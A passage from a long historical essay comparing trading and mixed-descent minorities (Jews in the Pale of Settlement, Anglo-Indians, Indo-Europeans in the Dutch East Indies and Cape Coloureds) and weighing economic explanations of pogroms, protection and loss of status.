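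Even when every kind of trouble coincided, the danger depended on how much of the local lending and grain trading was done by Jews. The estimated chance of a pogrom was about zero where their share was smallest, with no Jewish lenders and 17.6 percent of grain traders Jewish, and 12.5 percent where every lender and grain trader was Jewish. Jewish dominance of other trades, such as selling household goods, did not raise the risk.

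Nobody assigned Jews to lending in one district and tailoring in another, and Grosfeld and colleagues admit that they have no outside source of variation in the Jewish shares. If Jews had tended to become lenders where their neighbours already hated them most, the hatred could explain the pogroms. To test this, the researchers checked where anti-Jewish violence had occurred before 1800 and where antisemitic books had appeared in the eighteenth century. After they controlled for how much Jews and others differed in occupation overall, neither measure was related to the Jewish share of lending or grain trading. The link between these shares and pogroms also held when they compared neighbouring cells, and they conclude that it is causal.

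The checks make the main alternative less likely, but the measures are rough. The first measure is based on only three episodes of violence before 1800. The occupation figures come from the 1897 census, 16 years after the first wave of pogroms began, and by then the pogroms could have changed who lent money and where.

### Who attacked the Jews of the Pale

The data leave out the few attacks that police or soldiers carried out without civilians, so they mainly describe violence by civilians. Peasants carried out most of the attacks in 1881–82, after revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II, who had freed the serfs. Many former serfs feared that his successor would make them serfs again, and antisemites spread the rumour that Jews had killed Alexander. Radical monarchists known as the Black Hundreds organised some of the largest pogroms of the second wave. Peasants and militias both took part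 in the third wave, during the revolutions and civil war. Death tolls varied widely. Two people died at Balta in 1882, where attackers looted about 1,200 houses and shops, and as many as 1,700 people died at Proskurov in 1919.

Early historians thought that the tsar's government had arranged the pogroms to turn popular anger away from itself. Later researchers examined police records and found little support for this. The government reported 3,675 arrests for the pogroms of 1881 and put 2,359 people on trial. But the police failed to step in during some of the worst pogroms of the second wave. And in 1882, when the first wave was barely over, the government barred Jews from settling in the countryside and from owning or renting property there. South Africa's government would respond in much the same way after Durban, punishing rioters and also restricting their victims.

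Earlier violence in the same region fits the idea of a buffer more closely. In 1648 and again in 1768, Orthodox Christians revolted against the Polish nobles who ruled them, and killed Jews as well. Many Jews managed the nobles' estates and so collected the dues. According to the historian John Klier, whom Grosfeld and colleagues quote, Jews were not the main target of these revolts.

### A debt that could not wait

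Grosfeld and colleagues explain the pattern through debt. In ordinary times, Jewish lenders and grain traders gave peasants a kind of insurance. Peasants borrowed at planting time and repaid after the harvest. If the harvest failed, the lender often extended the debt for another year or forgave it, because he hoped to keep doing business with the borrower for many years. In times of turmoil he lost that hope, because a peasant who might soon be a serf again, or in the army, could not promise to be a customer next year. So lenders demanded their money when borrowers had none. The law favored the lender, and a policeman could seize a borrower's valuables or arrest him.

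A small example shows how this works. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a peasant owes a debt D and cannot pay it this year. If the lender presses him, the relationship ends. If the lender waits, he gives up D, but the relationship may continue and is worth v to him in each later year. The chance that it survives from one year to the next is p. Next year is then worth pv to him on average, the year after that p²v, and so on. These amounts add up to pv/(1 − p), so the lender is willing to wait if

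pv/(1 − p) > D

Suppose the debt is 10 and the yearly value is 3. In calm times, with p at 0.9, the future is worth 27 and the lender waits. If turmoil cuts p to 0.6, the future is worth only 4.5 and he wants his money now. The lender switches at a p of about 0.77. Even if the yearly value doubled to 6, the future at p = 0.6 would be worth only 9, still less than the debt. A lender can therefore demand repayment even from a very good customer when the next year is too uncertain.

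The example also shows why one kind of trouble was not enough. In a good year the peasant pays, so the lender doesn't have to decide whether to wait for repayment, and in a bad but calm year the lender is willing to wait.

Anger at lenders became anger at Jews where nearly all the lenders were Jewish. Ruined peasants there could blame all Jews for refusing to help them, even those who were not lenders, such as tailors. Grosfeld and colleagues found weaker effects in districts that grew more wheat, the main cash crop. Farmers there may have had more grain in reserve and less need for loans.

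The data behind the debt explanation include no records of individual loans, so nobody has shown that the lenders of a particular town called in their debts in the week before its pogrom. Grosfeld and colleagues rely on historians of Russian credit for evidence that lenders used to forgive debts, and infer that this practice broke down. They also reject scapegoating, because they argue that people looking for a scapegoat would not care how a Jew earned his living. But that argument rules out only the crudest form of scapegoating, since a rumour that Jews had murdered the tsar could have spread everywhere and done the most harm where people already owed Jews money.

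### Where trade protected a minority

If peasants depended on Jewish lenders, they also had a reason to keep them safe. Elsewhere, dependence does seem to have protected trading minorities. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, compared Indian towns that had been overseas trading ports in the Middle Ages with other towns. Between 1850 and 1950, the old ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, and from 1950 to 1995 they were still about half as prone. This was despite their being poorer and having more mixed populations, both of which many people would expect to cause trouble.

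From roughly the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean. The annual pilgrimage to Mecca brought merchants together in a huge textile market that non-Muslims could not enter. Hindus could not easily build a rival market, and robbing Muslim merchants would not have given them the merchants' contacts in Arabia. Almost any Muslim could join the trade, including recent converts, so Muslim merchants competed with one another and their Hindu customers got better prices. In 1528 a Muslim cleric on the Malabar coast remarked on how well Hindu rulers treated Muslims, who were less than a tenth of the population, and attributed this to the trade they brought.

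Merchants might have chosen towns that were already friendly, so Jha looked at ports that had grown up beside natural harbours, which attract ships whatever the townspeople think of strangers. Those towns were just as peaceful as the other medieval ports. Medieval ports that later silted up and lost their shipping were just as peaceful too, but modern ports showed no such effect. This suggests that something from the medieval period outlasted the trade.

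Jha thinks it was local institutions, and his main example is the Bohras, a community of Muslim traders descended from Hindu converts in Gujarat. Their leaders left the inland city of Ahmadabad around 1657 to escape religious persecution, and later made their headquarters in the port of Surat. Many Bohras sold goods that higher-caste Hindus preferred not to handle, so they seldom took business from their neighbours. They also paid for clinics that anyone could use, and helped people of other faiths after disasters. One Bohra told Jha that a landlord turned him away for being a Muslim, then changed his mind on learning he was a Bohra. But in December 1992, after a Hindu crowd destroyed a mosque in the northern town of Ayodhya, rioters killed well over a hundred people in Surat, most of them Muslims in the newer industrial districts.

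A minority can also lose this kind of protection when other people learn to do its work. Before the Reformation, the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, which left much of the business in Germany to Jews. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestants were freer to lend. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) found that anti-Jewish publishing and persecution of Jews then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. The shift was larger in cities where Jews had already been moneylenders.

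Martin Luther's hatred of Jews is a rival explanation, since late in life he called for their expulsion. *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali 2018), an earlier version of the study, compared areas under Lutheran rulers with areas under Calvinist ones. John Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Luther and more accepting of lending at interest. If preaching had driven the change, Lutheran areas should have changed more, but Calvinist areas changed more. In 1882 Jews still had a smaller share of banking and finance in the Protestant parts of Prussia than in the Catholic parts.

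After the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells, and towns across western Europe killed or expelled them. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) found that towns where Jews provided important services were less likely to do so. Towns that lost a larger share of their people to the plague were also less likely to, perhaps because the survivors needed every useful person.

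This seems to contradict the findings from the Pale, where pogroms were more likely if Jews controlled lending. The difference may be whether the minority could still provide its service during the crisis. A plague town that spared its lenders could expect to borrow from them again. In the Pale, turmoil stopped the credit, so peasants no longer had much to gain by sparing the lenders. This is a guess about two very different societies, but it fits the debt example, in which the outcome depends on whether lending will continue the next year.

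### Conditions for safety

These studies suggest that a trading minority is safer when it provides a service that others value and cannot easily copy or seize, and when it shares the gains with them. Jha set out these conditions in a formal model. If the majority does not need the service, it loses nothing by driving the minority out. If other people can learn the work, some of them will want the minority gone to take over its customers. If the minority's wealth is in land or goods, attackers can seize it and use it without the owners. And if the minority keeps most of the profit, robbing it becomes tempting in a crisis, when people care more about this month than about trade in later years.

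Durban's Indians met few of these conditions. Africans valued cheap shops and places to live, but some wanted to run the shops themselves, and tenants saw little of the gain from high rents. Amin seems to have thought that Asian businesses were easy to seize. He could take the buildings, but not the suppliers, credit and experience that had kept the businesses going. The Asians' skills did not protect them, because a skill protects its owner only if the attacker knows he cannot replace it and cares about losing it. The officers who received the shops gained from the expulsion even as the country became poorer.

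The Batavia massacre shows another limit. The Company valued its Chinese traders and could not quickly replace them, as it discovered afterwards, but for a few days fear of an uprising mattered more. The conditions describe what attackers stand to lose, so they work best when attackers weigh those losses before acting.

Rocking Our Priors' *what prevents hindu muslim conflict*, a summary of Jha's argument for a podcast, lists another condition, that the more vulnerable group should have somewhere else to go. A merchant whose services people need can protect himself by threatening to move to another port. In Jha's model, however, being able to leave makes a competitor a better target, because an attack is more likely to drive him away for good. The British law of 1968 took away some of East African Asians' freedom to leave when they were already under pressure.

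The evidence from the Pale adds a condition that depends on the times rather than on the minority. Customers and traders both need to expect that they will still be dealing with each other next year. That expectation can break down without a war or revolution. Grosfeld and colleagues compare the pogroms with the Deccan riots in nineteenth-century India, when peasants attacked moneylenders after British legal reforms had upset the old understanding between them. In that case the British, as the moneylenders' patron, did the damage, apparently without meaning to.

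### Absorbed, or left in peace

Thailand had Chinese traders and peasants who resented them, but it never had a massacre on the scale of the one in Batavia. Siamese kings used Chinese merchants as traders and tax collectors for centuries, and gave noble titles to the most successful. Many Chinese men married Thai women. Their children could become Thai by taking Thai names, speaking the language and entering the king's service, and within a few generations many families no longer thought of themselves as Chinese. King Taksin, who reunited the country after the Burmese destroyed its capital in 1767, had a Chinese father.

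The Chinese in Thailand were not always left in peace. In 1914 King Vajiravudh published an essay that insulted them by comparing them to Jews. From the late 1930s, the government closed Chinese schools and reserved some occupations for Thai citizens. In September 1945, soldiers and Chinese residents fought in the streets of Bangkok's Chinatown. Even so, Chinese families continued to assimilate, and several recent prime ministers have had Chinese ancestors. They assimilated partly by choice and partly because the government made it hard to remain Chinese.

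The Parsis, who follow the Zoroastrian religion of ancient Persia, stayed a separate group, and for most of their history they married almost entirely among themselves. Under British rule they prospered as brokers, shipbuilders and mill owners, mainly in Bombay. Nobody expelled them when the British left in 1947, although on many accounts a wealthy group with a distinct religion should be in danger once its patron leaves.

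The Parsis fit some of the conditions for safety. Rich Parsis gave generously, including to hospitals and schools that served other communities, and Parsi mills employed large numbers of Hindus and Muslims. The community was also tiny, and the 2011 census counted about 57,000 Parsis in India. Some of its leading men had changed sides well before the British left. Dadabhai Naoroji helped found the Indian National Congress, which led the campaign for independence. Other Parsis stayed loyal to Britain, and in one case this made the whole community a target. In November 1921, many Parsis in Bombay defied a nationalist boycott to welcome the Prince of Wales. Crowds attacked Parsis, some Parsis struck back, and more than 50 people of different communities died in several days of rioting.

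Writers who start from lists of victims, such as the Chinese in Indonesia, the Igbo in Nigeria and the Armenians in the Ottoman Empire, tend to find trade, separateness and a powerful protector in the victims' histories. The Parsis had all three and were largely left alone, so a list of victims cannot show that these traits are dangerous.

The study of the Pale avoids this problem for a single minority because it counts every place in every year, with or without a pogrom. Even in the worst conditions, when hunger and turmoil coincided with Jewish dominance of lending and the grain trade, about seven in eight places had no pogrom that year. But Grosfeld and colleagues chose the Pale because the violence there gave other languages the word "pogrom", so the 12.5 percent pogrom rate is no guide to the risk for trading minorities elsewhere.

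## Anglo-Indians and other mixed-descent groups in colonial service

In 1687 the directors of the East India Company, the trading company that later ruled much of India, wanted their soldiers in Madras to marry local women. They offered a gold coin called a pagoda to the mother of each child. A married soldier was more likely to stay, and his sons could serve after him. About a century later the directors barred such sons from the Company's better posts. British policy towards people of mixed descent kept changing until Britain left India in 1947, mostly according to how useful they were at the time.

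### Welcomed, then shut out

For much of the eighteenth century, the sons of a Company officer and an Indian woman could hope for careers like their father's, and the daughters often married officers. But in 1786 the Company's directors stopped orphans of mixed descent in Calcutta from going to England for the schooling that led to higher posts. In 1791 they barred Eurasians, as the British came to call people of mixed descent, from most of the Company's service. By 1795 the army would take them only for jobs such as drummer, bandsman or farrier.

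One common explanation is that the British feared a revolt. According to Charlton-Stevens (2012), in *Decolonising Anglo-Indians*, they had seen people of mixed descent lead revolts in the Americas, as in Haiti, and thought the same could happen in India. The dates fit poorly, because the great revolt in Haiti began only in August 1791, five years after the order about the orphans and some months after the ban on employment. A smaller rising did take place there in 1790, however. Another explanation is competition for jobs. The directors could hand out posts as favours, and a post that went to an officer's son in Calcutta could not go to a nephew in England. Deshmukh (2022), in *On 'Passing'*, adds a third explanation, that racism was hardening in Europe. Of the three, competition for jobs best explains why the directors acted when they did.

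Despite the ban, the Company went on hiring Eurasian clerks, and the historian Christopher Hawes warned that some of the cases of repression that the community's own writers later cited are misleading. In 1830 Eurasian petitioners claimed that all the highest officers on the Company's staff in Calcutta had wives of Indian descent. The petitioners may have exaggerated to help their case, but social separation was clearly not yet as strict as the official rules.

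Even so, the ban did lasting damage. *Some Comments on Stereotypes of the Anglo-Indians Part 1* (Mills 1996), published in a journal devoted to the community, describes how many families fell into poverty while others founded schools and businesses. Some soldiers, including the cavalryman James Skinner, took commands under Indian princes, and many of these soldiers changed sides when the British went to war with those princes. Parliament eased some of the restrictions in 1833.

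### Railways and telegraphs

In 1857 much of the Company's Indian army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. George Brendish, a young telegraph operator of mixed descent in Delhi, got a warning through to the Punjab before he escaped. After the revolt, according to Mills, the governor-general, Lord Canning, gave Eurasians preference for jobs in the expanding state services. The railways hired the largest share, and others joined the telegraph, customs, survey and forest services.

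The British had a practical reason to care who held these jobs. In 1901 they had about 61,000 British soldiers in a country of 294 million people. Those soldiers could put down a revolt only if somebody could telegraph for them and they could get there quickly by train. A strike by engine drivers might have been as dangerous as a mutiny. From 1902 until 1920 the government reserved two-thirds of the posts in the Telegraph Department for Anglo-Indians.

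Charlton-Stevens argues that the British deliberately paid these workers more than Indians to buy their loyalty. This is partly an inference from how closely British officials watched spending, which makes him doubt that they would have overpaid anybody by accident. A memorandum from 1907 supports him. In it, C. J. Stevenson-Moore, a senior intelligence official, proposed companies of Eurasian police that would each cost 60,000 to 70,000 rupees a year, compared with 20,000 for a company of Bengalis. He thought the extra money was worth spending because the government could rely absolutely on Eurasians' loyalty. His superiors did not take up the plan. The government had also disbanded the Eurasian military units raised during the revolt, partly because they cost as much as British troops and officers trusted them less. Although the British paid extra for reliable telegraphists, they hesitated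 to do the same for soldiers until 1916, when they were short of men for the First World War.

### A new name and an uncertain number

Eurasians disliked the word "Eurasian". The barrister David Sutherland complained in 1880 that it would fit a cross between a Norwegian and a Japanese. They preferred "Anglo-Indian", which until then had meant a British person living in India. The government adopted their preferred name in the 1911 census, though some British people resented losing it.

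The census counted 87,030 Eurasians in 1901 and 100,451 Anglo-Indians in 1911. Charlton-Stevens gives later counts of 113,090 for 1921, 138,359 for 1931 (excluding about 22,000 in Burma) and 140,422 for 1941. He also cites the historian Satoshi Mizutani's estimate of about 160,000 for 1911, nearly 60 percent more than the census found. The census missed many Anglo-Indians who told the enumerator they were European, and it wrongly included some Indian Christians with Portuguese surnames who said they were Anglo-Indian. Officials knew about both errors but could not measure either properly. On any of these figures, Anglo-Indians were well under a tenth of one percent of the population.

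### Four ranks

British employers in India roughly ranked their staff. Men recruited in Britain were at the top, and the others called them "covenanted" after the contracts that brought them out. Domiciled Europeans, who claimed wholly European ancestry but had settled permanently in India, came next, followed by Anglo-Indians and then Indians.

Members of the second rank, the Domiciled Europeans, were supposedly white. A British family in India could stay in the top rank for generations if it sent its children to school in Britain. A family that could not afford the fares fell to the second rank, and its children picked up a local accent that marked them. Other British people then suspected them of having an Indian grandmother, often correctly. In the slang of the time, an Anglo-Indian was "eight annas" and a Domiciled European "fifteen annas", out of the sixteen in a rupee.

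On the Eastern Bengal Railway in 1914, a European stationmaster earned 250 or 300 rupees a month and an Indian one between 35 and 100. Managers attributed such gaps to the cost of a European way of life and home leave. In the early 1920s, Indian members of the new central legislature asked who held each grade of guard on the North-Western Railway. The table gives the answer, as Charlton-Stevens reports it, with some of the smaller groups combined.

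| Class of guard | Europeans | Anglo-Indians | Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (highest) | 145 | 111 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 150 | 108 | 50 |
| A (lowest) | 0 | 0 | 558 | 8 |

An official told the legislators that the railway promoted guards by merit, without regard to race or creed.

This order gave Anglo-Indians a strong interest in British rule and many reasons to dislike the British. An Anglo-Indian guard had a better job than an Indian with more schooling could get, and he would probably lose that advantage if the British left. But he might also spend years working under a young man from England who knew less about trains than he did. Mills (1996), in *Some Comments on Stereotypes of the Anglo-Indians (Part II)*, objects to the idea that such people were simply "lackeys". One man she spoke to remembered an English supervisor in an army store who could barely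 read or write, though the job was mostly keeping records. A few Anglo-Indians did more than complain. The brother of Eric Stracey, an Anglo-Indian police officer, joined the Indian National Army, which fought beside the Japanese against Britain in the Second World War. Most Anglo-Indians stayed loyal, but partly because they had few alternatives.

### Passing as European

If an employer set pay by ancestry, a worker could earn more by claiming a different ancestry. Fair-skinned Anglo-Indians said they were Domiciled Europeans, and Domiciled Europeans tried to seem British. People often explained a dark complexion by claiming a Spanish or Portuguese grandfather. According to one Anglo-Indian writer, an officer in the First World War told his comrades that his visiting mother was the family's old nursemaid.

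Roy Nissen, a railway accountant interviewed in 1989, called himself a Domiciled European. His Anglo-Indian friends called him a fair Anglo-Indian, and he laughed about it. His sister married a clerk from Britain, joined better clubs and saw less and less of him. In 1938 the Calcutta Swimming Club turned Nissen down. It let him in years later with his brother-in-law's help, but he never felt at home there.

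Scholars disagree about how common it was for Anglo-Indians to pass as European. Charlton-Stevens considers it widespread, and cites a 1911 official enquiry that found that three in ten of the "Europeans" in certain towns were Anglo-Indians. Deshmukh reports that the officials in charge of the 1931 census proposed taking 30,000 off the European total for the same reason, which was more than a fifth of the number of Anglo-Indians they had counted. Mills thinks writers have exaggerated the habit and made a whole community look ashamed of itself. The official figures are guesses by people who were already suspicious, but two guesses this large, made twenty years apart, make it hard to believe that passing was rare.

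Passing as European helped those who did it but hurt the Anglo-Indians who stayed behind. The community's leaders wanted large numbers because they were bargaining for posts and seats, and each successful family that left took away money and a possible leader. Henry Gidney, who led the main Anglo-Indian association between the wars, mocked those who passed as albinos who had denied their birthright. His association excluded people with an Indian father and a European mother, and asked applicants for the same proofs of parentage that its members hated giving to employers.

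### Rifles on the platform

When Nissen joined the East Indian Railway, he had to agree in writing to serve in the Auxiliary Force, a part-time reserve for Europeans and Anglo-Indians. He had been drilling with cadets since his schooldays. As a railwayman he went to camp each winter and turned out with a rifle during strikes and protests.

Mills puts the Anglo-Indian share of this force at 75 percent. Gidney told a London conference on India's future that Anglo-Indians made up 27,000 of its 34,000 men. That would have been most of the fit men of working age in a community of about 138,000, so he probably counted Domiciled Europeans as well. He also had a motive to overstate the number, because he was asking for special protection in return. The force had only a handful of men in most districts, but everybody in the big railway towns knew its members.

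"We were the buffer", Nissen said. He meant that the government could send out the part-time soldiers of the Auxiliary Force and avoid another Amritsar, where in 1919 soldiers under a British general had fired on an unarmed crowd and killed hundreds. But C. N. Weston, a teacher in Bangalore, wrote in 1938 that the force "often has to fire and kill", and that this made Indians hate Anglo-Indians. He pointed out that railwaymen could not get their jobs without joining. Gidney also admitted that the duty set his people against their "Indian brothers".

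### The patron retreats

Britain gave elected Indians a larger say in government in 1919, and they soon demanded Indianisation, the replacement of Europeans by Indians in state jobs. The policy extended from judges and generals down to much lower posts. Legislators asked about firemen and ticket collectors, and some wanted these jobs to go to "pure-blooded Indians". Many Indian applicants were better qualified than the Anglo-Indians who held them and had no reason to see the arrangement as anything but favouritism.

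The government replied that Anglo-Indians were already Indians. In 1925 a British minister said that they were natives of India for purposes of employment, but that their status "approximated" that of British subjects for education and internal security.

Gidney and his colleagues lobbied in London for years and got reserved posts into the Government of India Act of 1935. The minister responsible then described the provisions as "purely declaratory". In the telegraph service, Anglo-Indians and Domiciled Europeans held 1,314 of 2,562 operators' and telegraph masters' posts at the end of 1933, but the new rules reserved only 20 percent for them, or about 512. The government made up the total with clerks' jobs in post offices, which few of them had wanted before. Pay also fell. A new fireman on the East Indian Railway started on 80 rupees a month in 1925, but on 30 from October 1934. Some Anglo-Indians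 put their savings into a farming colony called McCluskiegunge, where they hoped to live apart from the coming Indian state. It attracted too few young people and never supported itself.

In 1942 a British mission told Anglo-Indians that their safeguards would not continue after independence. Gidney died that year, and a lawyer named Frank Anthony succeeded him. Anthony told Anglo-Indians to be "Indian by nationality, Anglo-Indian by community" and began to make friends in the Congress party, which appalled many of his members.

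### The settlement and its time limits

Anthony got more from Congress than he had expected. India's constitution, which took effect in 1950, abandoned separate electorates for minorities but let the president nominate up to two Anglo-Indians to the lower house of parliament if voters had elected too few. It also kept posts reserved for Anglo-Indians in the railways, customs, and post and telegraphs for ten years. Recruitment would continue as it had before independence for the first two years, and the number of reserved posts would then shrink by about a tenth every two years.

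The nominated seats also came with a ten-year limit, which parliament renewed each decade. In December 2019 it passed the 104th Amendment, which extended the reserved seats of other groups but not those of Anglo-Indians, which lapsed in January 2020. The government argued that hardly any Anglo-Indians remained. A minister cited a census figure of 296, while the community's representatives put the number at several hundred thousand. Deshmukh notes that only six years earlier, a report by the government's own ministry for minorities had described the community's problems with jobs, schooling and housing.

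Many had left by then, though nobody has a reliable total. Families with some money went first, mainly to Britain and later to Australia, often because they worried about their children's prospects. Anthony opposed emigration because every departure weakened his bargaining position. He filled the association's journal with letters from emigrants who hated the weather and wanted to come home.

### How far the buffer claim holds

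The British stopped protecting Anglo-Indians as a buffer group when doing so became difficult, much as the status-gap account would predict. From 1919 they met Indian demands partly by conceding Anglo-Indian jobs, which was easier for them than conceding their own. Gidney called this taking "the line of least resistance".

It is less clear how much of the anger meant for the British fell on Anglo-Indians. Weston, Gidney and Nissen, who all knew the Auxiliary Force well, said it put Anglo-Indians between the British and the crowds, and two of them said it bred ill will. If that anger had lasted, the best opportunity for revenge came in 1947, when British power was collapsing and several hundred thousand people, possibly more than a million, died as Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs attacked each other across the new border with Pakistan. Yet there was no general attack on Anglo-Indians. According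 to Mills, Anglo-Indians ran refugee camps in northern India and helped people of every religion, Congress leaders later praised the Auxiliary Force, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru expressly thanked the community.

Mills was defending the community, and a prime minister's thanks do not show what a striker thought of the man who had pointed a rifle at him. The reserved posts and seats are stronger evidence, because Congress had to give something up to grant them. It gave up little, since the group was tiny, the privileges had an end date, and India needed experienced railwaymen after many Muslim staff had left for Pakistan. Even so, Congress is unlikely to have granted the privileges if its supporters had been demanding punishment.

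### The Indo-Europeans of the Dutch East Indies

In what is now Indonesia, the Dutch treated people of mixed descent better in law than the British did. Charlton-Stevens notes that they distinguished socially between mixed and "pure" families but gave both the same legal status. A child was legally European if the Dutch father married the mother or acknowledged the child. Otherwise the child usually grew up as an Indonesian. The 1930 census counted about 240,000 Europeans among some 60 million people. Officials did not count people of mixed descent separately, but historians think they made up well over half of the Europeans. They worked as clerks, policemen, railwaymen and overseers, much as Anglo-Indians did. Because they were legally European, they could not buy farmland, which the law reserved for Indonesians.

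Japan conquered the Dutch East Indies in 1942 and interned most of the people who had come from the Netherlands, but on Java it left most Indo-Europeans outside the camps. Living outside became more dangerous after Japan surrendered in August 1945 and Indonesian nationalists declared independence two days later. The Allies ordered Japanese troops to keep guarding the camps until Allied forces arrived, which gave many of the interned Dutch armed protection that Indo-European families outside did not have.

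From October 1945 into early 1946, bands of young nationalists attacked people they thought were on the Dutch side. They killed Indo-European and Dutch men, women and children, Chinese residents, and Indonesian officials. They also killed Moluccans and Menadonese, peoples from the eastern islands who had supplied many colonial soldiers. The Dutch call this period the Bersiap, after the fighters' cry of "be ready". The new republic interned tens of thousands of Indo-Europeans and Dutch people, some for their own safety.

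Estimates of the dead vary widely. Older registers list about 3,500 Dutch and Indo-European victims. The historian William Frederick estimated 25,000 to 30,000, including many of the missing. A large Dutch research programme that reported in 2022 estimated roughly 6,000 and found no good basis for the higher figures. None of these totals includes all the Chinese and Indonesian victims.

The Dutch sent an army to take the colony back and fought until 1949. Under the peace agreement, Indo-Europeans had two years to choose Indonesian citizenship, but most kept their Dutch nationality. In the early 1950s the Dutch government tried to discourage those it considered too "eastern" from coming to the Netherlands. They came anyway, and more followed in 1957, when Indonesia seized Dutch businesses and told Dutch citizens to leave. About 300,000 people, most with some Indonesian ancestry, moved from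 Indonesia to the Netherlands in the two decades after the war.

### What separated the two outcomes

Size does not explain the difference, because both groups were too small to threaten anybody by themselves. India had about one Anglo-Indian for every 2,800 people in 1941, and the Indies had perhaps one Indo-European for every 350.

The violence around independence was on a far larger scale in India than in Indonesia, even though India negotiated its independence from Britain and Indonesia fought the Dutch for its own. Anglo-Indians were mostly safe because the killers chose their victims by religion, and Anglo-Indians were not Hindu, Muslim or Sikh. The British had also announced that they were leaving, so attacking their former helpers would have achieved nothing. In Java in 1945, the Dutch were coming back, and an Indo-European clerk looked like someone who would work for them again.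 Three years of Japanese occupation had also given many young Indonesians military training, and for some weeks no government controlled the streets.

Citizenship mattered too. The British had classed Anglo-Indians as natives of India, which their leaders had resented as an insult for decades, but by 1947 this status made it fairly easy for Anthony to present them as an Indian minority like any other. The Dutch had been more generous and had made Indo-Europeans legally European, so the group was already on the Dutch side in law when the fighting began. Their largest organisation had also stayed loyal to the Netherlands. Individuals could still side with the nationalists. Ernest Douwes Dekker, who was of mixed descent, had founded a pro-independence party in 1912 and served briefly as a minister in the republic in 1947.

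These conditions occurred together in each country, so two cases cannot show how much each one mattered. The Burghers of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, offer a rough check. They had mixed descent, with Dutch and Portuguese ancestors, and many worked as clerks for the British. Ceylon became independent peacefully in 1948, and nobody massacred them. But in 1956 a new law made Sinhala the only official language, which damaged the prospects of clerks who worked in English, and many Burghers left for Australia. Like the Anglo-Indians, they survived but lost their advantage at work, which suggests that a patron's peaceful departure does much more to protect a group's safety than its jobs.

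Legal status also affected emigration. Dutch nationality had put Indo-European families in danger in 1945, but in the 1950s it allowed them to enter the Netherlands despite the government's reluctance. Anglo-Indians who wanted to move to Australia in the same years first had to persuade an official that they looked European enough.

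## Cape Coloureds under segregation, apartheid and majority rule

The Anglo-Indians lost their patron when the British left India in 1947, but South Africa's Coloured people lived under theirs, a series of white governments, until 1994. Those governments ranked them above Africans, a word that in South Africa usually means the Bantu-speaking majority, but took away their votes, many of their homes and much of their choice of work. Since 1994 they have lived under governments that the majority elected. Coloured people have also been far more numerous than the Anglo-Indians ever were. Throughout the twentieth century they made up at most 9 percent of South Africa's population, and about nine in ten of them lived in the western third of the country.

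### Many peoples, one name

Europeans, the Khoisan (the Cape's indigenous herders and hunters) and people whom the Dutch had enslaved in Asia and Africa had children together from early in the Cape's colonial period, but for about two centuries nobody treated all their descendants as one people. The historian Mohamed Adhikari therefore thinks a popular South African joke gets the history wrong. In the joke, which he retells in *Burdened by Race* (2009), the Coloured people came into being nine months after Jan van Riebeeck, the first Dutch commander at the Cape, landed in 1652.

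The groups that became the Cape Coloureds began to merge more quickly after the British colonial government freed the Khoisan from restrictions on their movement in 1828 and ended slavery in 1834–38. Most were poor labourers who shared a culture acquired at the bottom of colonial society. The diamond and gold discoveries of 1867 and 1886 then drew large numbers of Africans into the same towns to compete for the same work. The established labourers claimed better treatment than the newcomers, arguing that they themselves were "civilised" and partly European. "Coloured" became their usual name in the late 1880s.

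The mixed ancestry was much older than the Coloured group, which formed when its members had something to gain by setting themselves apart. Jacobs (2007), reviewing Adhikari's *Not White Enough, Not Black Enough*, adds that the usual definition, "people of mixed race", assumes that black and white were already two fixed categories.

Adhikari (2006), in *Hope, Fear, Shame, Frustration*, argues that Coloured identity changed surprisingly little from 1910, when four British colonies formed the Union of South Africa, to the end of white rule. The four nouns in the title stand for the lasting features of that identity. Coloured people hoped that whites would accept them, feared that the state would reduce them to the position of Africans, felt shame about racial mixture, and were frustrated because they were too few and too poor to change much.

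Hope and fear led to contradictory politics. The African Political Organisation, the main Coloured party from 1902 until the 1940s, protested against racial discrimination. But its president, Abdullah Abdurahman, said in 1910 that his duty was to defend Coloured people's rights as distinct from those of Africans. In 1920 the Coloured teachers' association turned away a group of African teachers who wanted to join. The shame came partly from how others spoke about Coloured people. In 1983 Marike de Klerk, whose husband later became president, told a reporter that they were "the leftovers".

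Other historians give whites a larger role in creating Coloured identity. Gavin Lewis's 1987 political history treated it as a category that whites had imposed. Many opponents of apartheid went further and called it a fiction meant to divide the oppressed. Vivian Bickford-Smith and James Muzondidya describe a two-way process, shaped by pressure from those in power and by the initiative of Coloured people themselves. Adhikari answers those who see the identity as imposed by distinguishing it from status, since a government can decide which school a girl attends but cannot make her think of herself as Coloured.

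This distinction is useful but does not settle the matter. Much of Adhikari's evidence comes from newspapers, a teachers' journal and political organisations, all run by a small educated class. He also accepts that the state rewarded people for organising by race, and such rewards can shape an identity over several generations. *The Population Registration Act and Popular Understandings of Race* uses interviews from Sydenham, a formerly Coloured part of Durban. It found many people whom officials had first classified as Coloured under apartheid, so for them the status clearly came before the identity.

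### A vote lost by degrees

In 1853 the Cape Colony gave the vote to men of any race who had enough property or income. Acts of 1887 and 1892 tightened these qualifications, and from 1910 only whites could sit in parliament. In 1930 parliament extended the vote only to white women, which, as Adhikari notes, cut the influence of the Coloured vote by more than half. In 1936 it removed the Cape's African voters from the common roll.

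Under the constitution, Parliament could still remove Coloured voters from the roll only by a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. The National Party had won the 1948 election by only a few seats and was far short of two-thirds. Its motive for removing them was electoral as well as racial, because most Coloured voters supported its opponents and could tip the result in several Cape seats.

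In 1951 the government passed its bill by ordinary majorities in each house, arguing that the old guarantee no longer bound a sovereign parliament. The country's highest court struck the law down in March 1952. Parliament then declared itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down. In 1955 the government enlarged the court, and it also enlarged the upper house from 48 members to 89 and filled it with its supporters. The government got its two-thirds majority in 1956, and the enlarged court upheld the result.

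Coloured men in the Cape now voted on a separate roll and could elect only four members of parliament, all of them white. A 1968 law abolished those seats. Unlike the Anglo-Indians' safeguards, which had expired on a timetable, the Coloured guarantee had no end date, but it delayed a determined government by only five years.

### The register

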